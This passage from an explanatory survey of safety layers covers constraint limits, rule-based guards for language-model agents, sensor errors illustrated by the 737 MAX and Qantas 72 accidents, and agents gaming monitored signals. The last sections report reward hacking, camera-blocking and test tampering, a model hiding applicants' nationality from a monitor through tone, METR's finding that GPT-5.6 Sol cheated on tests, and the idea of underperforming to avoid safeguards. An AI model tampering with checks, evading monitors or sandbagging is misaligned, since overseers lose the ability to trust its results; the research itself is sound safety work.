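
λ ← λ + α · (average cost − d)

λ rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below the limit, but never drops below zero. This automates the search for a suitable penalty but, like a fixed penalty, does not prevent violations during training.

The best policy under such a limit may choose at random. The robot in the earlier example falls on 4% of its trips along a ledge, while the detour is safe. Ignoring the discount factor, if the limit is one fall per 100 trips, the robot can take the ledge on a quarter of its trips. This meets the limit exactly, but each trip along the ledge still has a 4% chance of a fall.

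An average also doesn't distinguish small, regular harm from a rare disaster. Suppose one water-tank policy spills 1 litre every day, and another spills nothing for 999 days and 1,000 litres on the next. Both average 1 litre per day. Kushwaha and colleagues describe several stricter kinds of limit, which distinguish the two policies.

| Limit | 1 litre every day | 1,000 litres on one day in 1,000 |
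|---|---|---|
| Average of at most 1 litre per day | Allowed | Allowed |
| Average of at most 5 litres over the worst 1% of days | Allowed (1 litre) | Forbidden (100 litres) |
| At most a 0.05% chance per day of spilling more than 10 litres | Allowed (0%) | Forbidden (0.1%) |
| At most 2 litres on any day | Allowed | Forbidden |

The second limit uses conditional value at risk, a measure common in finance. Only the last limit rules out a large spill.

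A limit on discounted cost can allow a policy that is certain to crash. A common way to limit the probability of a crash is to set the cost to 1 when a crash occurs and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 adds only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, to the discounted cost. A policy that always crashes at step 500 therefore satisfies a limit of 0.01, even though that limit appears to cap the crash probability at 1%. For long runs, a designer should leave the cost undiscounted or limit the failure probability directly.

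If the limit d is zero and costs cannot be negative, the average cost can meet the limit only if the probability of any cost is zero, so the constraint amounts to a bound at every step. Otherwise, average limits suit costs that accumulate gradually and can be repaired or paid for, such as energy use or wear on a machine. Kushwaha and colleagues note that designers usually enforce stricter limits with a separate safety layer.

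### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent uses a language model to choose actions such as running code, sending an email or transferring money. Its possible states include the contents of files, websites and other people's accounts, so nobody can list them all in a game. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, instead check individual actions against rules. They provide a small language in which each rule has three parts:

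- A trigger, such as an attempt to transfer money or a change in the environment.
- A check, which is a list of conditions. For example, the recipient is not a family member.
- An enforcement, which applies if all the conditions are true. It can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a predefined action or have the language model reconsider.

The layer monitors the agent's proposed actions, their inputs and the resulting observations. Like the post-shields described earlier, it intervenes before an action takes effect. Evaluating the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, which is negligible for agents that need 10 to 25 seconds per task.

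In one of three areas where they tested hand-written rules, Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, such as reading sensitive files or installing untrusted software. They report that the rules intercepted over 90% of the unsafe programs. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The rate rises to 91% after excluding 58 unflagged programs that were harmless because the agent failed to produce the bug that the instruction asked for. The researchers also reviewed the 333 flagged programs and let 58 of them run because they could not cause harm, so the figure of over 90% includes some false alarms.

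In the second area, a simulated household robot without rules completed hazardous tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop, at rates of up to 79% in a category. With rules, it completed no hazardous tasks in any of the ten categories, while its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%. In the third area, a self-driving system that had broken traffic rules in eight scenarios complied in every run once the layer was active.

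These rates show that the language can express the necessary rules and that the layer enforces them. They are weaker evidence about new hazards, because the researchers wrote the coding agent's rules from the risk descriptions in the same test set. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, using a tenth of the cases as examples, the rules caught 87% of the remaining risky programs. For the robot, the generated rules caught only 71% of the hazardous tasks, though 96% of the tasks they blocked were hazardous. In the driving tests, where o1 had no examples, its rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios.

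Even full compliance with the rules would not by itself guarantee safety. For a rule on tool calls, the observable is whether the rule's conditions are true. Keeping it in range implies safety only if no harmful action gets past the conditions, and that requirement can fail in the same ways as it does for physical systems.

- A hazard may have no rule. The rule about family members does not check the amount, so an agent that should send $100 to the user's son could send $10,000.
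- Actions may be harmful only in combination. Reading a private file and sending an email can both be acceptable, but not if the email contains the file. AgentSpec's conditions can refer to earlier actions, so a rule could cover this case, but somebody has to write it.
- Harmful and harmless actions may look alike. One of the researchers' examples treats a website as trusted if its address is on a list, but the address doesn't show whether somebody has changed the page since.

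An agent can also carry out the same action in different ways. A condition that searches a program for the command "rm", which deletes files, misses a program that deletes them by another method. Blocking "rm" might even lead an agent to find such a method, which is a form of gaming.

AgentSpec's rules also do not predict where an action may lead. This is usually harmless for the household robot, which can stop before pouring the water, but a car that waits until a rule applies may already be too close to an obstacle to brake in time. *Pro2Guard* (2025), a follow-up by the same research group, learns a Markov model from recorded runs and intervenes when the predicted probability of reaching an unsafe state exceeds a threshold. This makes it similar to the probabilistic shields described earlier. Like them, it depends on its model, and somebody still has to define which states are unsafe.

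### Can model-based guarantees extend to advanced AI?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that highly capable AI systems need the kind of guarantees that shields provide. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the water tank example, the world model corresponds to the abstraction, the specification to the rule about the level, and the verifier to the algorithm that solves the game.

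The argument for this approach is that a proof can cover every situation in the model, while tests cover only the situations somebody tried, and a capable system may behave differently in others. As with the tank's shield, the proof need not depend on how the agent makes decisions, which would help greatly with systems whose inner workings are largely unknown.

One objection is that nobody knows how to specify harm in general. For the tank, harm can be specified as a number of litres, but for an agent that advises people, writes software and negotiates contracts, it includes deception, bad advice and damage that appears years later. The rules generated for the household robot show the difficulty on a small scale. o1 turned an instruction not to pour liquids with unsafe results into a rule that banned all pouring, including watering plants. Another rule, against heating unsuitable objects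 on a stove, did not cover a kettle full of wine. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise requirements, but these help only with hazards that somebody has already anticipated.

The world model is also disputed. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs are about symbols, while the physical world has no complete set of rules from which to derive a guarantee. The designer then faces the same choice as with the tank's unreliable valve, on a much larger scale. Leaving something out of the model invalidates the proof, but allowing for everything, including anything people might do with the system's output, may leave no safe action.

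The framework already accounts for part of this objection, because its guarantees are explicitly relative to the world model and can be probabilistic. Later work measures some of the uncertainty in a model. Scarbro and Mangal, for example, derive intervals for perception errors from data. But their method assumes that the model of how the system moves is exact. The intervals also reflect the conditions under which the data were collected, and error rates may differ during use. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists obtaining a reliable world model and maintaining guarantees when the world changes as open problems for shielding in general.

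An advanced AI could design a controller for a water tank or a power grid, and a verifier could check the finished controller against a model of that system. This avoids much of the difficulty, because the proof would not have to cover the AI itself and engineers can state precisely what the controller must not do. It seems feasible wherever shields already work, but the guarantee covers only the controller's behaviour, not the AI's other actions. For an agent with open-ended internet access, the evidence so far supports rules against particular actions, but not a proof that the agent will do no harm.

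## Wrong sensor readings and state estimates

A safety layer checks a sensor reading, or an estimate calculated from several readings, against a bound. The reading or estimate can differ from the true value. If the tank holds 97 litres and the gauge shows 90, the shield acts as it would at 90.

### How readings go wrong

| Error | Example for the tank | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The water ripples, and the reading jumps between 58 and 62 while the tank holds 60 | Varies from reading to reading, around zero on average |
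| Bias | The gauge always shows 3 litres too little | Constant |
| Delay | The gauge shows the level of two seconds ago | Up to 4 litres when the level rises by 2 litres per second |
| Stuck value | The float jams and the gauge shows 50 from then on | Can grow to half the tank |
| Unfamiliar input | A neural network reads the level from a camera image, and steam covers the glass | No known limit |

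Averaging several readings reduces noise but does not remove a bias, and it adds a delay. If the level rises by 2 litres per second and the layer averages the last five one-second readings, the average equals the level two seconds ago, which is 4 litres too low. A known delay is easier to handle, because the layer can calculate how far the value may have moved during that time.

The last row of the table covers learned perception models, which are trained on examples to estimate a state from camera images or laser scans. Their measured accuracy applies only to inputs like those they were trained on.

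### The tank with a faulty gauge

With an exact gauge, the shield lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres or less and close it at 4 litres or more. If the gauge is only accurate to within 2 litres, a reading of 91 can mean 93 and a reading of 6 can mean 4, so the limits on the reading tighten to 91 and 6. The safety proof still holds because the shield now allows an action only if it is safe at every level consistent with the reading. However, the usable range is smaller. If the gauge reads 2 litres too high, the shield blocks opening the valve at a true level of 90 litres, which it would allow with an exact gauge.

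A shield that uses only the latest gauge reading can keep the tank safe even if the reading is off by as much as 46 litres. No such shield exists for errors of up to 47 litres, because a reading of 47 could then mean that the tank holds 1 litre, where a closed valve must open at once, or 94 litres, where it must stay closed.

A gauge stuck at 50 litres gives a reading far from both limits, so the shield allows the agent to open the valve and leave it open. If the tank really holds 50 litres when the gauge sticks, it can overflow 25 seconds later. The shield can't detect the fault by checking readings against its model, because the model allows a constant level both with the valve open, if inflow equals outflow, and with it closed, if nobody uses any water.

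If the gauge is stuck at 99 litres when the tank holds only 50, the shield keeps the valve closed. The shield then causes the violation itself, because the tank can run dry in 50 seconds even if the agent tries to add water the whole time.

### A margin that covers the largest error

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extend the idea of tightened limits to continuous systems. An ordinary barrier function h requires that h never fall faster than αh. Its rate of change has two parts, the change A(x) that happens without any action and the effect B(x) · u of the action u, so the condition is

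A(x) + B(x) · u ≥ −αh(x)

The layer doesn't know the true state x. It has an estimate x̂, which differs from x by at most ε. Dean and colleagues replace the condition with a stricter one that uses only the estimate:

A(x̂) + B(x̂) · u − ε · (K_A + K_h + K_B · ‖u‖) ≥ −αh(x̂)

The constants K_A, K_h and K_B limit how much A, αh and B can change per unit of distance between two states. Since x is at most ε away from x̂, A(x) can be lower than A(x̂) by at most ε · K_A, and αh(x) can be lower than αh(x̂) by at most ε · K_h. The effect of the action can be overestimated by at most ε · K_B · ‖u‖, which grows with the size of the action because the action multiplies any error in B. The margin covers the sum of these three errors, so any action that meets the stricter condition at the estimate also meets the ordinary condition at the true state.

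For the car approaching a wall, h was the distance that would remain after full braking. If only the distance reading is uncertain, the condition simplifies to the original one with h − ε in place of h. At 10 m/s, with a measured distance of 20 m and α = 1 per second, the car could coast if the sensor were exact. With an error of up to 2 m, it has to brake at 1 m/s² or more, as if the wall were 2 m closer.

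Errors in speed have a larger effect. At 10 m/s, an unnoticed extra 1 m/s lengthens the braking distance by 2.1 m, and at 20 m/s by 4.1 m. The constants must hold for the whole safe set, so the margin for the highest speed also applies at low speeds, where it makes the layer more cautious than necessary.

A larger error also leaves fewer states in which the layer can find an acceptable action. Dean and colleagues show that the condition can be met throughout the safe set if, in every state x,

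ε < max { ‖B(x)‖ / (2K_B), (A(x) + αh(x)) / (2(K_A + K_h)) }

One of the two terms has to be large enough, meaning that either the action strongly affects h or the system is comfortably safe without any action. The factor of 2 appears because the designer has to allow for every estimate that a true state could produce, and then for every true state that could have produced that estimate.

This formula turns a safety requirement into a requirement for the sensor. For a learned perception model, it also shows where the designer needs more training data. Dean and colleagues assume that part of the model's error shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples from nearby states, so halving that part takes four times as many examples. They acknowledge that this assumption is simplified. The theorem requires a limit on the error in every state, while machine learning research mostly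 concerns average error.

### Segways with wrong position readings

Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. The safety layer had to keep the Segway's pitch angle within a range. In one test, they shifted the measured angle by a constant 0.2 (presumably radians, or about 11°). The Segway left the safe set with an ordinary barrier function but stayed inside it with the measurement-robust one.

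In another test, a learned model estimated the Segway's position and pitch from virtual camera images. The researchers trained it on 800 images and set ε to 0.2. The robust layer again kept the Segway safe and the ordinary one did not. But the largest error during the robust run was 0.201, slightly more than the theorem allows for, which shows that the bound on a learned model's error is only an estimate.

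In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) used a real Segway that had to stop within 2 m of its starting point. They combined the robust condition with a backup controller to ensure that a safe action exists. A camera system estimated the Segway's position, and they set ε to 0.4 m after comparing these estimates with more accurate measurements. They then drove the Segway forward at 1 m/s.

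With the ordinary layer, the estimated position stayed within the limit while the real Segway crossed it after 6.7 seconds. In a simulation where the estimate was always 0.4 m short, the same failure occurred after 3 seconds. The robust layer kept the Segway within the limit in both settings. It recalculated the action 250 times per second on the hardware, so the extra terms did not make the method too slow.

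In this experiment, the margin shortens the distance the Segway can travel. To be safe with an error of 0.4 m, the layer has to stop the Segway at an estimated position of 1.6 m or less. If the estimate is exact, the last 0.4 m of the track go unused. If it is 0.4 m too high, the Segway has to stop after 1.2 m.

Both papers show individual runs, so they demonstrate the effect but give no failure rates. The researchers also estimated some of the constants K by sampling states and taking the steepest slope they found. A steeper slope between the samples would make the margin too small. Both teams also describe adding a slack variable, which lets the layer break the condition, with a large penalty, when no action satisfies it. This keeps the software from failing, but the guarantee doesn't apply while the condition is broken.

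### Adapting the margin to unfamiliar inputs

The guarantee holds only while the error in the state estimate stays below ε. A value of ε measured in clear weather may not hold in fog. A very large ε would cover more cases, but the safety layer might then find no acceptable action even in clear weather.

In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) instead increase the margin when an input looks unfamiliar. Their method needs a score for the perception model's uncertainty, which they tried calculating in two ways. The first uses a deep ensemble, five networks trained from different random starting points, and measures how much their estimates disagree. The second, SCOD, uses a single network and compares its sensitivity to the new input with its sensitivity to the training data.

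1. Before deployment, the designer runs the perception model on familiar examples with known true states. For each example, the designer divides the model's error by its uncertainty score.
2. The largest of these ratios becomes a fixed factor φ, with a separate value for each state variable.
3. During operation, the layer multiplies φ by the score of the current input. The result takes the place of ε in the robust condition.

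In one experiment with SCOD, φ was 0.037 for the distance to an obstacle, and the average score on familiar inputs was 4.28, which gives a margin of about 0.16 m. On unfamiliar inputs the average score was roughly 2.5 times as high, so the margin grew to about 0.4 m.

In that experiment, a small simulated racing car had to get past an obstacle using a laser scanner. Yun and Azizan trained the perception model on small round obstacles and tested the car on much larger squares, triangles and stars, with 1,000 runs per row.

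| Safety layer | Obstacles | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | Familiar | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary barrier function | Unfamiliar | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Adaptive margin, SCOD | Unfamiliar | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Adaptive margin, deep ensemble | Unfamiliar | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The ensemble's score often rose tenfold or more on the new shapes, which widened the margin so much that the car usually stopped. With SCOD, the result depended on a cleaning step. A familiar example with a very low score and an ordinary error produces an enormous ratio of error to score, so Yun and Azizan discard examples whose scores are far from the average. When they discarded almost none, the share of runs that reached the goal fell to 28.3%.

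In a second experiment, a simulated four-legged robot used a camera, and the controller deliberately steered it towards an obstacle. In fog, and with a cube in place of the familiar sphere, the ordinary layer let the robot collide in 97 of 100 runs. With either adaptive margin, it never collided. The robot had no goal to reach, so the test does not measure how much the margin hampered it.

The theorem requires the error to stay within the margin at all times. With SCOD, the true distance lay within the margin around the estimate in only 20.6% of time steps, and the true angle to the obstacle in 54.4%, so the absence of collisions does not follow from the theorem. A wider margin probably made the car turn away earlier, which was enough for these obstacles. Because the theorem's requirement was not met, Yun and Azizan claim empirical assurance rather than a proof. If 1,000 independent runs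 end without a collision, the collision rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for similar obstacles in the same simulator.

The experiments also did not include a robust layer with a fixed margin, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from adapting the margin and how much from having one. The method fails if the perception model is wrong and the score is low, and five networks trained on the same data may well agree on the same mistake.

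### When the correction causes the harm

Two well-documented aviation accidents, neither involving machine learning, show how a false sensor reading can make an automatic correction harmful. In both, the false reading was of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. Lowering the nose prevents this, so a system that lowers it automatically when the angle is high is a sensible safety layer as long as the reading is right.

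The Boeing 737 MAX had such a system, MCAS, which tilted the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, reconstructs the crash of Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018. Engineers had replaced an angle-of-attack sensor the evening before, and a self-test afterwards showed no current faults. From the take-off run until the recording ended, the left and right sensors differed by about 21°, with the left showing 18° and the right −3° at one point.

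About two minutes after take-off, the crew finished retracting the wing flaps, and the automatic trim pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew extended the flaps again and trimmed the nose back up. After they fully retracted the flaps a second time, the automatic trim activated 26 times in six and a half minutes. The captain countered it repeatedly, keeping the trim setting mostly between 4.5 and 6.3 units. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were mostly shorter. Within 45 seconds the setting fell from 5.4 to 0.3 units. At the end, the first officer was pulling on the control column with 93 pounds of force while the aircraft descended at more than 10,000 feet per minute. All 189 people on board died.

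The aircraft had a second sensor, but MCAS did not use it on that flight. Indonesian investigators found that relying on a single sensor made the system vulnerable to false input, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX with erroneous angle-of-attack readings crashed in Ethiopia.

Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, had three independent units for this data and compared their values. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, describes what happened on 7 October 2008. At 37,000 feet, one of the units began to send out brief false values, or spikes, and marked many of them as valid. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to spikes in the angle-of-attack values by pitching the aircraft down. The command lasted less than 2 seconds, but it threw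 almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. The crew landed safely at Learmonth in Western Australia.

The computers were protected against false values. They normally used the average of the angles from units 1 and 2. If one of these clearly deviated from the other two units, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for single spikes but not for several spikes 1.2 seconds apart, apparently because the next false value arrived just as the stored one expired. The ATSB knows of no other case in over 28 million flight hours in which this flaw led to a pitch-down command.

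Neither aircraft was about to stall when its system intervened. The correction caused the harm, as it does when the tank's gauge sticks at 99 litres. A wider safety margin would not have helped, because a layer that allows for an error in the angle of attack lowers the nose earlier, which guards against a stall but brings the aircraft closer to the ground. A margin only protects against the hazard the designer expects, and a correction usually moves the system towards some other hazard.

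### Remedies and the failures they leave open

When two sensors disagree, a safety layer can detect that one is wrong but not which one. With three, it can use the middle value. If unit 1 of an A330 reports 50° while the other two report 2.5°, the average of units 1 and 2 is about 26°, but the middle value of all three is 2.5°. If each sensor fails independently on one flight in 1,000, two or more of the three fail on about three flights in a million.

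That figure assumes that the sensors fail independently. If 1% of failures affect all three sensors at once, such shared failures occur on ten flights in a million, more than the three from independent failures. The three units on the A330 had separate sensors but, as the ATSB notes, were of the same design. The spikes later occurred in a different unit of the same model on another aircraft, so identical units can share a weakness. Using different kinds of sensors, such as a float and a scale that weighs the water in the tank, makes a shared fault less likely, but both can still fail together if they share a power supply.

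The software that combines the readings can also be at fault. On Qantas 72, two of the three units worked normally throughout the flight. *A333, en-route, West of Learmonth Australia, 2008*, a summary that quotes the final report, says the manufacturer introduced the flaw when it redesigned the algorithm to fix an earlier problem. Airbus has since changed the algorithm again, and according to the ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, false data from any one unit no longer affects it.

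A plausibility check can catch errors even with a single sensor. The tank's level cannot rise by more than 2 litres per second, so a jump from 50 to 80 must be an error. The check misses the gauge stuck at 50, because a constant level is plausible. Adding a flow meter would solve this. If 2 litres per second flow in and nothing flows out for ten seconds, the level must rise by 20 litres, and a gauge that still shows 50 is wrong. On the Lion Air flight, comparing the two sensors would have revealed the fault before takeoff.

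A strict check may also discard a correct reading during the kind of emergency the layer is meant to handle. If a burst pipe adds 5 litres per second to the tank, the check rejects the true level as impossible. Self-tests, by contrast, can miss real faults because they only detect the ones they were designed to detect. The A330's units had built-in tests for almost every potential problem the manufacturers had identified, but not for this one.

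The designer can also limit the layer's authority so that a false correction does less damage. The limit has to apply to the total effect of repeated corrections. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS ran for at most about ten seconds at a time, but it could start again each time the pilots counteracted it. A shield has the same weakness if it limits the risk of each step but lets an agent take that risk repeatedly. Even a single short correction can cause injuries, as happened on Qantas 72.

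Limiting a safety system's authority also reduces its protection when the sensor reading is right. Suppose a designer limits a car's automatic braking to 2 m/s² so that a false alarm cannot cause a rear-end collision. From 10 m/s, the car then needs 25 m to stop, instead of 10 m at 5 m/s². The A330 gives up some authority after certain failures, switching to a mode that warns the pilots of a high angle of attack but does not automatically protect against it. It can make this switch only if it detects the failure.

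A human override helps if the person has enough time and knows what is happening. AirlineRatings reports that Boeing followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, and that the Lion Air crew took longer. Neither the flight manual nor the training mentioned MCAS. A stall warning shook the captain's control column for most of the flight, the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed, and the first officer spent much of the time finding and reading a checklist. The ATSB judged the Qantas crew's response timely and appropriate, but a two-second command throws passengers out of their seats before anyone can override it. An override also lets a person cancel a correction that was right.

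For slower systems, a layer can gain time by working without the sensor. Suppose it detects that the tank's gauge has failed when the level is known to be 50 litres. With the valve closed, the level falls by at most 1 litre per second, so the tank cannot run dry for 49 seconds. With the valve open, it rises by at most 2 litres per second, so the tank cannot overflow for 24 seconds. By using these periods one after the other, the layer can guarantee the rule for 73 seconds. Somebody has to reach the tank within that time, and any delay in detecting the fault shortens it.

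## Agents that game the monitored signal

The sensor faults in the previous section occur regardless of what the agent does. An agent can also cause sensor errors, or learn to operate where they are largest, if this earns it more reward. An agent games the monitored signal when it keeps the monitored quantity in range without reducing the hazard.

### A furnace and its thermometer

Suppose an agent runs a furnace and earns more the hotter it gets. Let h be the heat, in units where anything above 1 is dangerous, so that h is both the reward and the hazard. A safety layer keeps the thermometer's reading at or below 1. The agent can also cool the thermometer. Tampering by an amount t lowers the reading to h − t and costs the agent 0.25t². The agent therefore maximises

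h − 0.25t², subject to h − t ≤ 1

More heat always increases the agent's reward, so the agent runs the furnace at the limit, where h = 1 + t. Its reward is then 1 + t − 0.25t², which is highest at t = 2.

| Tampering t | Heat h | Reading | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 2.25 | 1.75 |

The best choice is three times the safe heat, with the reading exactly at its limit. The log shows no violations.

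A safety margin helps less against tampering than against accidental faults. If the designer lowers the limit to 0.5, the agent still chooses t = 2 and runs the furnace at 2.5. To bring the heat down to 1, the limit would have to be −1, which is below the reading of 0 from a furnace that is switched off. A margin works only if something caps the tampering. For example, if the agent can cool the thermometer by at most 0.3, a limit of 0.7 keeps the heat at or below 1.

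A larger penalty on tampering reduces tampering, but not necessarily to zero. If the penalty doubles to 0.5t², the agent chooses t = 1 and h = 2. It still tampers because the first 0.1 of tampering adds a penalty of only 0.005 and allows 0.1 more heat. A penalty of 1.2t would prevent tampering altogether, since the penalty for each unit would exceed the reward from the extra heat.

Optimisation can increase the effect of the thermometer's errors even if the agent can't tamper with it. Suppose the furnace has ten operating modes, with thermometer errors from −0.9 to +0.9 in steps of 0.2. The errors average zero, so an agent that chooses modes at random and keeps the reading at 1 runs the furnace at an average heat of 1. An agent that maximises reward chooses the mode in which the thermometer reads 0.9 too low, and runs the furnace at 1.9. The thermometer is the same in both cases, so its average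 error across modes does not predict how hot the furnace will get.

The agent has a reason to game the monitored signal only if the highest reward lies beyond the bound. If the furnace's reward peaked at a heat of 0.8, within the bound, the agent would gain nothing by cooling the thermometer or looking for a mode with a large error.

### Three routes and what they require

| Route | Access the agent needs | Training signal that favours it |
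|---|---|---|
| Harm through an unmonitored channel | An action whose effects no sensor covers | A reward that rises with those effects |
| Influence on the sensor or the record | An action that changes the reading but not the hazard | A reward that the agent can collect only while the reading is in range |
| Errors in a learned safety model | None to the model itself, but enough attempts to come across its errors | A reward that is higher for some of the cases the model wrongly accepts |

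*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum cleaner ejects dust in order to collect it again. Limits on the cleaner's speed and its distance from the furniture would not prevent this, because neither measures the ejected dust. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes more generally that shields and constrained learning do not correct a wrong reward. An agent can satisfy every constraint and still earn a high reward in a way the designer did not want, which is called reward hacking.

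Learned safety models matter in reinforcement learning when nobody can write the constraint down. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) considers this case, where an algorithm has to infer both the cost function and its threshold. The inferred constraint should be equivalent to the true one. Where it is more lenient, the agent can earn reward by breaking the true constraint, as in the furnace mode with the largest error.

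An agent can take any of these routes without intending anything, or even representing the sensor as a sensor. If a random variation in its behaviour lowers the sensor reading and so raises the reward, training makes that behaviour more likely. Picking the highest-scoring item from a list can have the same effect.

### A gripper that only appeared to grasp

An early example comes from agents that learned from human judgements instead of a programmed reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a person compares pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. An algorithm fits a reward function to these choices, and the agent learns from that function. With about 900 comparisons, the method taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task that is easy to judge but hard to specify.

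OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes another simulated robot, which was supposed to grasp objects. It instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. The evaluators still saw only what the camera showed, so the fix did not rule out other misleading poses.

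Several measurements should be harder to fool than one camera. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, tested whether a language model can detect cases in which all the measurements are wrong. They built four datasets in which each text has several measurements and a true answer. In the simplest dataset, each text is a short program in which a robber and a protector act on a vault that contains a diamond. Three measurements then check the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed description. When all three indicate a diamond, the example is a "real positive" if the diamond is there and a "fake positive" if it is gone.

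Each of the eight versions of this dataset has 25,000 training examples. In 5,000 of them, the measurements are known to be right. Of the other 20,000, 10% are fake positives, but the detection method has no labels identifying them. The score is the probability that the method ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5.

On the vault programs, four methods beat simple baselines, but none matched a detector trained on the true answers. On a dataset of programming problems, where the measurements are test results, the baselines beat the specialised methods. A fake positive in that dataset could be a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first, which passes tests on 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. On a third dataset, stories about an AI system with a profit target, some methods scored below 0.5, so reversing their rankings would have made them more accurate.

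One of the better methods looks for signs of failed tampering. It learns from examples in which the measurements disagree, since disagreement suggests that something interfered with some of them. This helped on the vault programs and the stories, but it relies on failed tampering resembling successful tampering. The researchers wrote the tampering into the data themselves, so the benchmark measures how well a method detects tampering, not whether an agent would learn to tamper.

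### A blocked camera, easy tests and a loan monitor

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built three small environments to study agents that earn their reward by undermining its measurement.

The first example closely resembles the furnace. An agent on a grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the run when it detects a box in the hole, so the agent is supposed to score only once. The agent that maximised its total reward blocked the camera's view with a box and then pushed both boxes into the hole. The point for a second box offsets the penalty for 100 steps, so blocking the camera increases the total reward despite the extra steps. The researchers computed this policy directly from the rewards, so the result shows which behaviour maximises reward, not how easily a learning agent would discover it.

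In the second environment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solves programming problems in two steps. It first writes test cases, which earn points for being correct, and then a program, which earns points for passing them. Over ten training runs, ordinary reinforcement learning produced tests that were correct but too easy. The measured reward rose, but the programs did badly on tests the model had not written. The researchers had instructed the model to start out as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. This instruction may have affected what the model learned.

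In the third environment, the model rewrites a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan using only the rewritten text. A second model acts as a monitor and penalises any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality always predicts the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. The trained model's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, but its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. The model had passed on the nationality through subtle differences in the tone of the rewritten texts.

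The monitor's readings were thus almost perfect while the harm it was meant to prevent continued. But the monitor did not cause the model to hide the nationality. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still left the nationality out. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training.

### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

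Language models now also exploit the tests that measure them. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its set of software tasks in June 2026 to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In some tasks, it obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer.

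| How METR scores cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. Scoring cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Any undetected cheating still counts as success. The upper estimates also rest on very little data. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more.

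Suppose a company required stricter safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below this bound under the standard method and above it under the other two methods. Cheating raised the measured time horizon, so it would have triggered the safeguards sooner. To avoid the safeguards, a model would have to score lower than it could, and METR's numbers are not evidence of that.

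METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so overt, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also detect worse tendencies. If a future model cheated much less, METR might be more concerned, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cases is therefore ambiguous unless somebody can also measure how many the monitoring misses.

### Searching for the errors of a safety filter

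Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied a common way of using language models. The system generates N answers, discards those that a learned safety model classifies as unsafe, and selects the remaining answer that a learned reward model scores highest. They call it safety hacking when the selected answer passes the safety model but is unsafe.

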